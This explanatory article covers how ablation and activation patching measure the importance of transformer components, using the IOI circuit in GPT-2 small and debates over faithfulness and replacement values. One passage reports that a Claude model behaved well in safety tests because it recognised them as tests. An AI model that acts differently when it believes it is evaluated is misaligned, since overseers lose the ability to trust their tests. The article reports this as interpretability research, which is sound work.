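# How large an ablation effect must be to support a mechanistic explanation

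## What ablation and patching do, and what they measure

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A typical explanation describes what particular parts of the network do. For example, one part might detect which name in a sentence occurs twice, and another might copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers test such an explanation by removing a part's activity (its activation), or replacing it with activity recorded on another input, and measuring how much the output changes. This change is the effect size. How large it must be to support the explanation depends on what the experiment changes and what it measures.

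### The parts of a transformer

Most of these experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector called an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. At any depth, the vector at each token position is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream.

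Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes how much weight to give each position up to the current one, takes a weighted average of what it reads there, and adds a transformed version of that average to the residual stream at the current position. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network of neurons that works on each position separately. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, write the whole update at layer ℓ in one line:

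h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + MLP_ℓ + Σ_j a_(ℓj)

Here h is the residual stream at the last token, and a_(ℓj) is the output of the j-th attention head in layer ℓ. The formula has been used for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. It applies equally well to GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, on which researchers developed much of the method. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last token into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary.

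A head's output is one term in a sum, so an experimenter can replace it without changing the other terms from the same layer. Later layers then compute their outputs from the altered sum. An ordinary ablation or patch therefore measures the head's direct effect on the final output together with the effect of the resulting changes in later components. Path patching can separate the two by letting the change travel only along chosen connections.

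### The indirect object identification task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as this one:

"John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to"

The right next token is "Mary", the indirect object of the second sentence. "John" is its subject and occurs twice. A model can solve every prompt of this kind by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues attributed most of the model's performance to a circuit of 26 attention heads and tested that circuit quantitatively in several ways. The circuit includes three name mover heads, which copy whichever earlier name they attend to most, and four S-inhibition heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to the subject.

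A patching experiment also needs a corrupted prompt, which resembles the clean prompt but has a different correct answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, create one by replacing the second occurrence of the subject with the indirect object. In the milk prompt, Mary then gives the bottle, and the correct answer becomes "John". Because only one token changes, the two prompts have the same length and each position in one lines up with a position in the other. Both are also ordinary sentences of the same type.

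The usual output measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, with the indirect object scoring above the subject 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model's accuracy on the task is only 79.7%. Both can be true because the right name can score above the other name but below a third token. The logit difference excludes third tokens by design. It also does not register the effect of a head that raises every name's score equally, which is usually what a researcher wants when studying the choice between two names.

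To see what 3.56 amounts to, one has to go from logits to probabilities. The model's probability for a token w with logit z_w is

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Taking natural logarithms gives ln p(w) = z_w − ln Σ_v exp(z_v). The second term is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

ln p(Mary) − ln p(John) = z_Mary − z_John

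A logit difference is thus also a difference in log-probability. It is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms where bits use base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Adding one nat to the logit difference multiplies the odds of "Mary" against "John" by e, roughly 2.72. A logit difference of 3.56 nats makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Reducing the difference by 0.4 nats lowers that ratio to about 24.

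### Ablation and the two directions of patching

In an ablation, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and records the logit difference. The researcher then runs the model on the same prompt again, but replaces the chosen component's output with, for example, zero or the component's average output over many prompts. The later layers compute as usual on the altered residual stream, and the researcher compares the two logit differences.

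Activation patching takes the substitute from the same component's activation on a second prompt, which the researcher chooses. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats zero and mean ablation as forms of patching that don't use a second prompt. The second prompt lets the researcher control which information changes. A head's output on the milk sentence may encode that the text is English, that a name is due next, and some information about which name. Setting the output to zero removes all of this. A patch from the corrupted milk prompt changes only the part that depends on who is giving the bottle, since nothing else differs between the sentences.

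A patch can go in either direction. Putting corrupted values into a clean run is noising:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, where Mary gives the milk, and save the head's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, where John gives the milk, and overwrite the head's output with the saved one.
3. Compare the logit difference with that of an undisturbed clean run. A fall means that the clean run was relying on what the head normally supplies.

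In denoising, the researcher instead saves the head's output on the clean prompt, inserts it into a run on the corrupted prompt, and measures how far the answer moves back from "John" towards "Mary". Some papers call noising "resample ablation" and denoising "causal tracing", though "causal tracing" can also refer more narrowly to experiments that corrupt the prompt with random noise.

Researchers have patched the four S-inhibition heads in both directions. Wang and colleagues patched all four at once with activations from sentences in which the subject and the indirect object had swapped roles. GPT-2 small's mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one. Zhang and Nanda did the reverse, restoring the heads' clean values in corrupted runs. This recovered the full logit difference, with a score of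 1.04 on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run. Together, these results are strong evidence that the heads carry information about which name to avoid.

Noising and denoising often give different results without either being wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with a toy circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a third, C. Suppose C gives the right answer only when A and B both send it the clean signal. Noising either one breaks the answer, so noising identifies both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer, because B is still sending the corrupted signal. If C instead needs only one clean signal, denoising either component restores the answer, but noising either one has no effect because the other still sends the clean signal. Real transformers contain both arrangements, since some heads depend on earlier heads and some redundant heads work in parallel.

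Denoising a late component inserts an activation that was computed entirely from clean earlier activations, so it restores the results of earlier computation along with the component's own. A late head can therefore restore the whole answer even if it only passes on what an earlier head computed.

In exploratory work, researchers usually sweep over the model, patching one component at a time. Zhang and Nanda did this for every attention head in GPT-2 small and averaged over 500 prompts. With 144 heads, that takes 72,000 patched runs for each choice of corruption. The compute required is a real obstacle for larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common workaround, which is to estimate all the effects from gradients (attribution patching) and then run exact patching on the most promising candidates.

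### The effect on one example and the average effect

Write m(x) for the output measure on prompt x, here the logit difference, and m(x; c ← v) for the same measure when the researcher has forced component c to take the value v. The effect on example i is

Δ_i = m(x_i; c ← v_i) − m(x_i)

and the average effect over n examples is

Δ̄ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_n) / n

The first formula covers all the experiments above. In an ablation, v is zero or an average. In noising, x is the clean prompt and v comes from the corrupted one; denoising swaps the two prompts. A helpful component has a negative effect under ablation and noising, and a positive effect under denoising.

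Papers differ in how they calculate effects, so a reader has to check the details before comparing numbers. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, use the order given here, patched run minus clean run. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, subtract in the opposite order, which flips every sign. Opiełka and colleagues measure the probability of the right answer, where others measure a logit difference, and they insert a head's mean activation over clean runs. They average first over the prompts within each of 21 datasets and then over the datasets.

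Many papers report a share instead of a raw difference. Zhang and Nanda divide the denoising effect by the gap between the clean run and the corrupted run, which gives their scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues express several results as a percentage of the full model's logit difference.

Here is the arithmetic for a noising experiment on one head, with three invented prompts and invented values, for a model less sure of itself than GPT-2 small:

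| Prompt | Clean run | Patched run | Effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John gave a bottle of milk to | 1.8 | 0.5 | −1.3 |
| Anna and Tom … Anna gave a ball to | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Peter and Lucy … Peter gave a book to | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| Average | 1.33 | 0.93 | −0.4 |

The average effect is (−1.3 − 0.1 + 0.2) / 3 = −0.4 nats, a 30% fall from the average clean logit difference of 1.33. None of the three prompts shows an effect close to either figure. On the first, the odds of the right name fall from about 6 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. On the second, they barely change, and on the third, they rise slightly when the head carries the wrong information. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat the effect as a random variable that depends on the prompt and on the source of the substitute, not as a fixed property of the component.

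Suppose the researcher's explanation is that this head copies the indirect object's name to the output. An effect of 0.4 nats, or 30%, shows that the model's answer depends somewhat on the head's output, on these prompts and with this substitute. That isn't enough to support the copying explanation, because a head that only passed later heads information about which name to avoid could produce the same effect. So could a head with no particular role in the task, if the substitute disturbed the layers above it. The number alone also doesn't show whether 0.4 nats is a lot for one head in this model or about what a randomly chosen head would give.

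## Stating the claim that the effect has to support

Whether a drop of 0.4 nats is large depends on what the researcher wants to conclude from it. Any reliable drop is enough to show that the head matters on these prompts. But if the claim is that the head produces most of the model's preference for the right name, ablating the head should remove most of that preference. The researcher therefore has to state the claim and work out what effect it implies before judging the size of the drop.

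In statistics, an estimand is the quantity that would settle a question if one could compute it exactly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false positives in the field, lists measuring a quantity that doesn't match the claim as one of four basic ways an interpretability result can fail. Testing more prompts can't fix this mismatch, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

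### Five kinds of claim

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks claims about a component from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. Here is the ranking applied to a head that supposedly copies the indirect object's name:

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would refute it |
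|---|---|---|
| Correlation: the head's activity varies with the answer | The head attends more to "Mary" when the model is surer of "Mary" | The association vanishes on new prompts |
| Decodability: the head's output contains the name | A simple classifier reads the name from the output on new prompts | The classifier does no better than one fitted to an untrained network |
| Intervention effect: changing the output changes the answer | Ablating the head reliably shifts the logit difference | The shift is indistinguishable from zero |
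| Specific contribution: the head matters for this task in particular | The shift is larger here than on other tasks, by more than it is for random heads | Ablation harms unrelated tasks just as much |
| Mechanistic role: the head copies the name it attends to | The output raises whichever name the head attends to, and redirecting its attention changes the answer to match | The output doesn't favour the attended name |

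Neither correlation nor decodability shows that a model uses a piece of information. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how researchers first read attention patterns as explanations, then found that very different patterns could produce identical predictions. Classifiers can read a word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, with over 97% accuracy, yet removing that information barely affects BERT's ability to predict words. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a simple classifier could predict reviewers' sentiment with some success even from the activations of a randomly initialised BERT given 300 sentences from film reviews.

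An ablation can establish an intervention effect and, with suitable controls, a specific contribution. Huang's own ablations of five GPT-2 heads support only an intervention effect. However large the effect, a mechanistic role needs different evidence, because an ablation measures how much a head matters and not what it does. Wang and colleagues supplied that evidence separately for the name movers. On average, these heads gave the indirect object 59% of their attention. Across 500 prompts, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output pushed towards that name (a correlation above 0.81). The researchers also calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, and found that name among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

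### Necessity, sufficiency and completeness

Claims about intervention also differ in what they imply about the rest of the network. A component is necessary if removing it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if it can reproduce the behaviour alone. A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary.

These properties require effects of different sizes. If a circuit is necessary, ablating it should cause a large drop in performance, whereas if it is sufficient, ablating everything else should cause almost none. The second test is the usual measure of faithfulness.

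Redundancy can make tests of necessity and sufficiency disagree. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, for example, when C needs a clean signal from only one of A and B, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Kadem and Zheng point out that the standard definitions assume that the effect of removing one component doesn't depend on whether another is present. They note that this assumption often fails in transformers.

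Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three types of connection in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour must include every input to the AND and ADDER gates, but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour must include every input to the OR and ADDER gates, but only one input to each AND gate. A circuit can therefore reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly while omitting half the routes that produce it.

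### The original tests of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues designed their evaluation around this problem, and the evaluation became a model for later work. They defined F(C) as the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit C work normally. To disable every other head, they replaced its output with its average output over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar and removes the information about which name occurs twice.

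Write M for the whole model, and C∖K for the circuit after the researcher has also disabled a set of heads K. The three criteria are then:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K within the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which disabling v as well as K makes a clear difference to F.

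The faithfulness gap was 0.46 nats out of 3.56, so the circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness is a stricter criterion because it requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers sampled them. Removing each of ten random subsets produced only small gaps between the circuit and the model, as did removing whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But when a greedy search added heads to the removed set one at a time to find damaging combinations, the gap reached 3.09 nats, nearly the size of the original logit difference. Most of the sets it found mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

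In the minimality test, removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original for some choice of K. Removing one head that detects repeated names lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60 when two other such heads were already disabled. Removing either of two backup name movers, which take over when the main ones fail, lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41. The test was lenient because the researchers could choose a different K for each head.

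A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's score, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it would have beaten the full circuit. Random and class-by-class removals showed that it was incomplete, because the model kept working after removals that disabled the simpler circuit. The greedy search, however, found similarly large gaps for both circuits. Together, the tests support the claim that the 26 heads account for most of the model's performance on these prompts, but not that they are the whole mechanism. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit fails the hardest tests.

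According to Chen and colleagues, later studies often replace the search over subsets with a single test: removing the entire circuit from the model and checking that performance collapses. This test takes much less computation and would expose a circuit that omits a redundant route, but it wouldn't show whether the circuit and the model respond the same way to partial damage.

### Average effects and counterfactual claims

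The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, association, is about whether A varies with B. The second, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, is about whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one level doesn't by itself justify a claim at a higher one.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this hierarchy to interpretability. Correlation and decodability are forms of association. A typical patching study belongs to the level of intervention and establishes that the average effect, Δ̄, is not zero over some set of prompts. Suppose that patching a name mover head changes the answer in the IOI task. Joshi and colleagues would accept that intervening on this head changes behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that the head is the IOI mechanism,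 since other routes may exist, or that the result will hold on all similar prompts.

Their example of a counterfactual starts with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Would it have answered "Rome" if layer 5 had held its activation from "The Colosseum is in"? Pearl's procedure has three steps:

1. Infer from the actual run whatever background factors determined it.
2. Change the activation.
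3. Recompute the result with those background factors held fixed.

Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step, because researchers lack a causal model for the other two.

For some questions this seems too strict. A transformer calculates its logits from the prompt without any random input, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and hold everything else about the case fixed. Each row of the three-prompt table in the previous section describes one such rerun. The difficulty returns when the counterfactual is about a concept, such as what the model would have answered if it had represented the landmark as being in Rome. The swapped activation may differ in much more than the city, and the researcher can't tell from the rerun which difference caused the effect. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching and counterfactual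 reasoning coincide. But an average effect clearly doesn't establish the effect on any one prompt.

Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used the language model Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, to grade 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims that received a valid score, the wording could imply a higher level than the method reached. A common case was a patching result presented as "the circuit" for a behaviour. Excluding cases that rest only on conventional phrasing lowers the share to 47%. Seven language models repeated the grading and agreed only moderately about the level of each claim, so both percentages are rough estimates. They describe the wording of the findings, not their accuracy.

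### One drop of 30%, three claims

In the invented three-prompt example, noising one head with activations from prompts with the opposite answer lowered the average logit difference of 1.33 nats by 30%. If the model is equally sure of its answer on those prompts, their logit difference is about −1.33 on the same scale. Noising a head that carried all the information about the names would therefore lower the logit difference from 1.33 to −1.33, a fall of 200%, and noising one that carried most of it should lower it by more than 100%.

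Claims about a whole circuit need other experiments. The last three rows of this table assume that the researcher ablates with averages over unrelated names, so a model left with no information about the names would score about zero.

| Claim | Experiment | Predicted fall | What a fall of 30% would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| This head contributes | Noise the head | Above zero, with no minimum | Supports the claim if it recurs on new prompts |
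| This head is the main route | Noise the head | More than 100% | Counts against the claim |
| This circuit is the whole mechanism | Ablate everything outside the circuit | About 0% | Something outside the circuit matters |
| This circuit is the whole mechanism | Ablate the circuit | About 100% | Most of the behaviour survives without the circuit |
| This circuit is the whole mechanism | Ablate one head, first in the full model and then in the isolated circuit | The same in both | Fits the claim only if both fall by 30% |

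The same number thus supports a modest claim about the head and counts against a strong one. For comparison, patching the four S-inhibition heads together caused a fall of 189%, close to the maximum. A head with an effect of 30% could still be the main route if other heads compensated for its loss, but the researcher would have to show that compensation separately.

### If an explanation only has to be useful

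Some researchers doubt that the strongest claims are worth pursuing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. They judge work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen to track progress on a real problem, and they recommend trying simple methods first.

One example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this work produced a safety-relevant change in behaviour without fully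 explaining the mechanism behind it.

On this view, an effect is large enough if it changes an outcome someone cares about, and does so better than a simpler method would. An effect of eight percentage points was enough because it overturned the test's conclusion. The 30% drop would not be enough if the goal were to make the model choose the other name, because the correct name still scored higher on all three prompts.

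If the goal is prediction, the size of the effect matters less than whether the researcher foresaw it. Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction. Their circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, so they expected that repeating the indirect object as well would lead the model to prefer the wrong name more often. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the part of the prompt where John gives the milk. The share of prompts on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the rise. This supports the account of what the circuit detects, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without that account.

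*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) requires an explanation to make predictions before anyone acts on it. In its example, a model may represent gender directly or rely on professions as a proxy, and both readings are equally reproducible. They predict different behavior on unfamiliar inputs, and only testing those predictions can show which reading justifies an intervention.

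Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is weak evidence about other settings unless researchers rule out explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues had such a failure themselves. They expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features, to generalise better to new kinds of data, but this mostly proved false. A pragmatic researcher therefore doesn't need to make a claim about the whole mechanism, but has to measure the effect in the setting where it will be used. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that tests of usefulness need controls and error estimates as much as other tests do. For a result like the 8% figure, one control would be to subtract a random direction of the same strength and measure how much the rate changes.

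## Choosing what replaces the removed activation

If a head carries all of a model's information about the names, patching in its output from prompts with the opposite answer lowers the logit difference by about 200%, but replacing its output with an average over unrelated names lowers it by only about 100%. The results differ because later layers always receive some vector in place of the original output, and they respond to that vector as well as to the loss of the original.

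### What each replacement removes and adds

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on prompt x into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and δ(x) is whatever is particular to this prompt.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros, which removes both the part that stays constant across prompts and the part that varies. It tests whether the model depends on any of that output. A head may add nearly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers can come to depend on that vector during training. Zeroing the head can then cause a large drop in performance even if the head carries no information about the names. *Thinking Sparks!* therefore treats a large effect under zero ablation only as evidence that the model fails when the heads' whole output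 is removed.

Mean ablation inserts μ and removes only δ(x). It tests whether the model uses the information that varies across the reference set, so the result depends on the set. An average over IOI prompts still encodes that a name should come next, whereas an average over general web text mostly doesn't. If the set is so narrow that the useful information hardly varies, mean ablation leaves that information in place and understates the component's role. Mean ablation can also overstate the role, because the average may be a value the component never outputs. For example, a head that always outputs one of two opposite vectors has an average near zero.

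The average also has to cover enough prompts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the IOI circuit's score rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. One likely reason is that an average over a few prompts is still biased toward the names in them.

Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on a donor prompt, x′, so it removes δ(x) and adds δ(x′). It tests whether the model's behaviour depends on which prompt the component is responding to. The donor can be a random prompt from the same set, or one that matches the original except in a chosen detail. If the donor's output supports a different answer, the effect includes a shift towards that answer. If the donor shares the relevant information, the effect shrinks. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name mover heads when they changed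 only the second mention of the subject. When they instead changed the subject's first mention and the indirect object, almost every variant of their method found all three.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a fourth replacement, the constant vector that least harms the model's predictions. Optimal ablation tests how well the model could do with no prompt-specific information from the component. By design, it gives smaller effects than the other methods.

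The choice of replacement can double the measured effect. Suppose a head's δ(x) adds 0.2 nats to the logit difference, later layers respond linearly, and the head's output on a prompt with the opposite answer subtracts 0.2 nats. Mean ablation then lowers the logit difference by 0.2 nats, and patching from the opposite prompt lowers it by 0.4. The invented head whose noising effect was 0.4 nats, or 30%, would thus show only 15% under mean ablation. Zero ablation would also give 0.2 nats if the model didn't depend on μ, but could give almost any value if it did.

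Zero and mean ablation are likely to agree when the mean activation μ is close to zero, which can be checked before ablating anything. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical tasks. In five models whose average activations were almost zero, the performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero.

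### Damage from values the model never meets

Training corrects a network's responses only to the activations that occur during training. If an experimenter inserts a vector unlike any of these, later layers may respond arbitrarily, and the output can get worse for reasons unrelated to what the removed component does. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before passing it to each component, so removing a large constant vector changes the scale of every other contribution to the stream.

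Zhang and Nanda saw this kind of damage when they compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One swaps a key token for a similar one, such as another name. The other adds random noise to the token's embedding, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. Swapping the name switched which name received most of the name movers' attention, but noise left these heads dividing it almost evenly, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads fully repaired the answer after a swap but recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference after noise. By some measures, noise also made a head that helps to detect the repeated name look harmful.

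The choice of corruption also changed where a model seemed to store facts. On 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", noise produced a clear peak in GPT-2 XL's MLPs around layer 16. Token swaps barely produced a peak, and the one from noise was two to five times as high. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that results from noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model the swaps gave the sharper peak. But they recommend swapping tokens wherever the task allows it, because a swapped prompt is an ordinary prompt and so produces ordinary activations.

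Values that are each ordinary can form an unusual activation when combined. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, where all activations lie within a circle of radius r. Two of these activations are (r, 0) and (0, r). Copying the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also measured departures from the usual activations in three common intervention methods.

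Some departures have no effect. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result, since W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a pathway dormant on ordinary inputs. Such a pathway can produce the answer the researcher predicted, making a wrong explanation look right. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) uses small edits to a pretrained model to create cases where researchers know which interventions mislead, then scores detection methods on those cases.

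The software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far a patched activation lies from the component's usual values, relative to their normal spread, and flags distances above 2. That threshold is too low for most components. If a head's output has 64 dimensions and varies roughly like a Gaussian, an ordinary activation lies at a distance of about 8. The library also labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference, but patching an important component would also have a large effect. Researchers using this check should set the threshold from ordinary activations and treat a flag as a reason to investigate.

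Comparing positions is more informative. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a patching experiment on Gemma 3 in which two neighbouring token positions had drifted equally little from their clean activations. Patching the first restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the second restored none (−1.4%). General damage is an unlikely explanation because it would have affected both positions, but the patch could still have activated a dormant pathway at the first.

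### How circuit scores move with the method

Miller and colleagues showed how much these choices matter for a whole circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the IOI circuit. The original study had given it a score of 87% by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages and treating each token position separately.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
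|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use activations from single prompts instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position | Consistently lower |

A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. This is awkward for the IOI explanation because it happens in the test that fits the explanation best, which ablates connections at particular positions. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of such connections, but they tested it by ablating heads. That method keeps every connection among the circuit's own heads, including those that the explanation omits.

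Two other circuits were similarly sensitive to the choice of replacement. One is in a small model that completes Python documentation, and its connection-level score was much higher with averages than with resampled activations. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced every activation in the model with an average, accuracy was about 33%, the level of guessing. When they used activations from athletes in other sports instead, accuracy was 0%, and the isolated circuit also scored 0%. The original study of this circuit was only meant to locate where recall happens, so the result doesn't refute it.

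The clearest case is a tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues studied. Its mechanism was already known because its weights were compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so a circuit can omit the connection and still work, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit has to include the connection.

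In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model and a similar one. They defined the correct circuits by zero ablation but ran the methods with resampling, and none recovered the circuits perfectly. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits by resampling and applied all three methods to connections, every method recovered the circuits perfectly.

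They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". They recommend zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include whatever decides that a name is due next, and mean ablation if the explanation takes that decision for granted. Scores still aren't arbitrary, because the method can be matched to the claim. A claim about connections should be tested by ablating connections, and a claim about particular positions by testing those positions. But a score describes a definite property of the circuit only if the method is fully described.

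### The constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could perform without a component. They write M(x) for the model's normal predictions on prompt x, and M_A(x, a) for its predictions when component A has the fixed value a. The optimal constant is

a* = argmin_a E_x [ L( M_A(x, a), M(x) ) ]

where E_x is the average over the task's prompts. The loss L is the KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original ones and is zero when they match. The component's importance is the gap that remains:

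Δ_opt = E_x [ L( M_A(x, a*), M(x) ) ]

No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

The reason for minimising is that a replacement can raise the loss in two ways. It can delete information that the model needs, or it can spoof, which means inserting information that makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or that contradicts what other components supply. Suppose a classifier has two equally common inputs, and its choice between two labels depends entirely on one component. Without that component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the same information is removed, but the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

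Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt has a lower expected loss than a*. Let g(a) be the expected loss when the activation is replaced with the constant a, so a* minimizes g. The expected loss of a random replacement is the average of g over the values it takes, which can't be lower than g(a*). The same bound applies to zero and the mean, since they are constants too. Because a* carries no information about the prompt, any loss above Δ_opt must come from spoofing.

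On IOI in GPT-2 small, this extra loss was most of the measured effect. The table covers all 156 attention heads and MLPs.

| Replacement | Average gap (nats) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random other prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Matched prompt with different names | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
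| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the effect of zero ablation was about nine times as large as that of optimal ablation, and the effect of mean ablation was three times as large. Zero ablation also changed which components seemed important, since its ranking correlated only weakly with the ranking from matched prompts. Optimal ablation came closest to the matched-prompt ranking, and it doesn't require anyone to design prompts. Optimal ablation and matched prompts also gave similar effect sizes for the median component, but their average effects differ by a factor of eight, so a few components must account for most of that difference.

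The replacement also affects how good a known circuit looks. With the other methods, automatic searches found circuits that had fewer connections than the hand-built IOI circuit and gaps about 85% lower. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better. Li and Janson take this to suggest that spoofing had made the hand-built circuit look worse than it was.

"Optimal ablation for interpretability" studies factual recall in GPT-2 XL by replacing the subject's embedding with an optimal constant instead of adding noise. This distinguished the layers that mattered from those that didn't more clearly than noise did. Restoring a window of five attention layers at the last token recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2% under noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise.

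Optimal ablation can still leave some spoofing, because sometimes no constant is neutral. The constant is fitted to preserve performance, so it may activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. If the right answer were "Mary" on every prompt, the constant could encode "Mary", and the head would seem to do nothing. The proof also covers only the loss that a* minimises, so another constant may change the logit difference less.

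### When zero and mean ablation disagree

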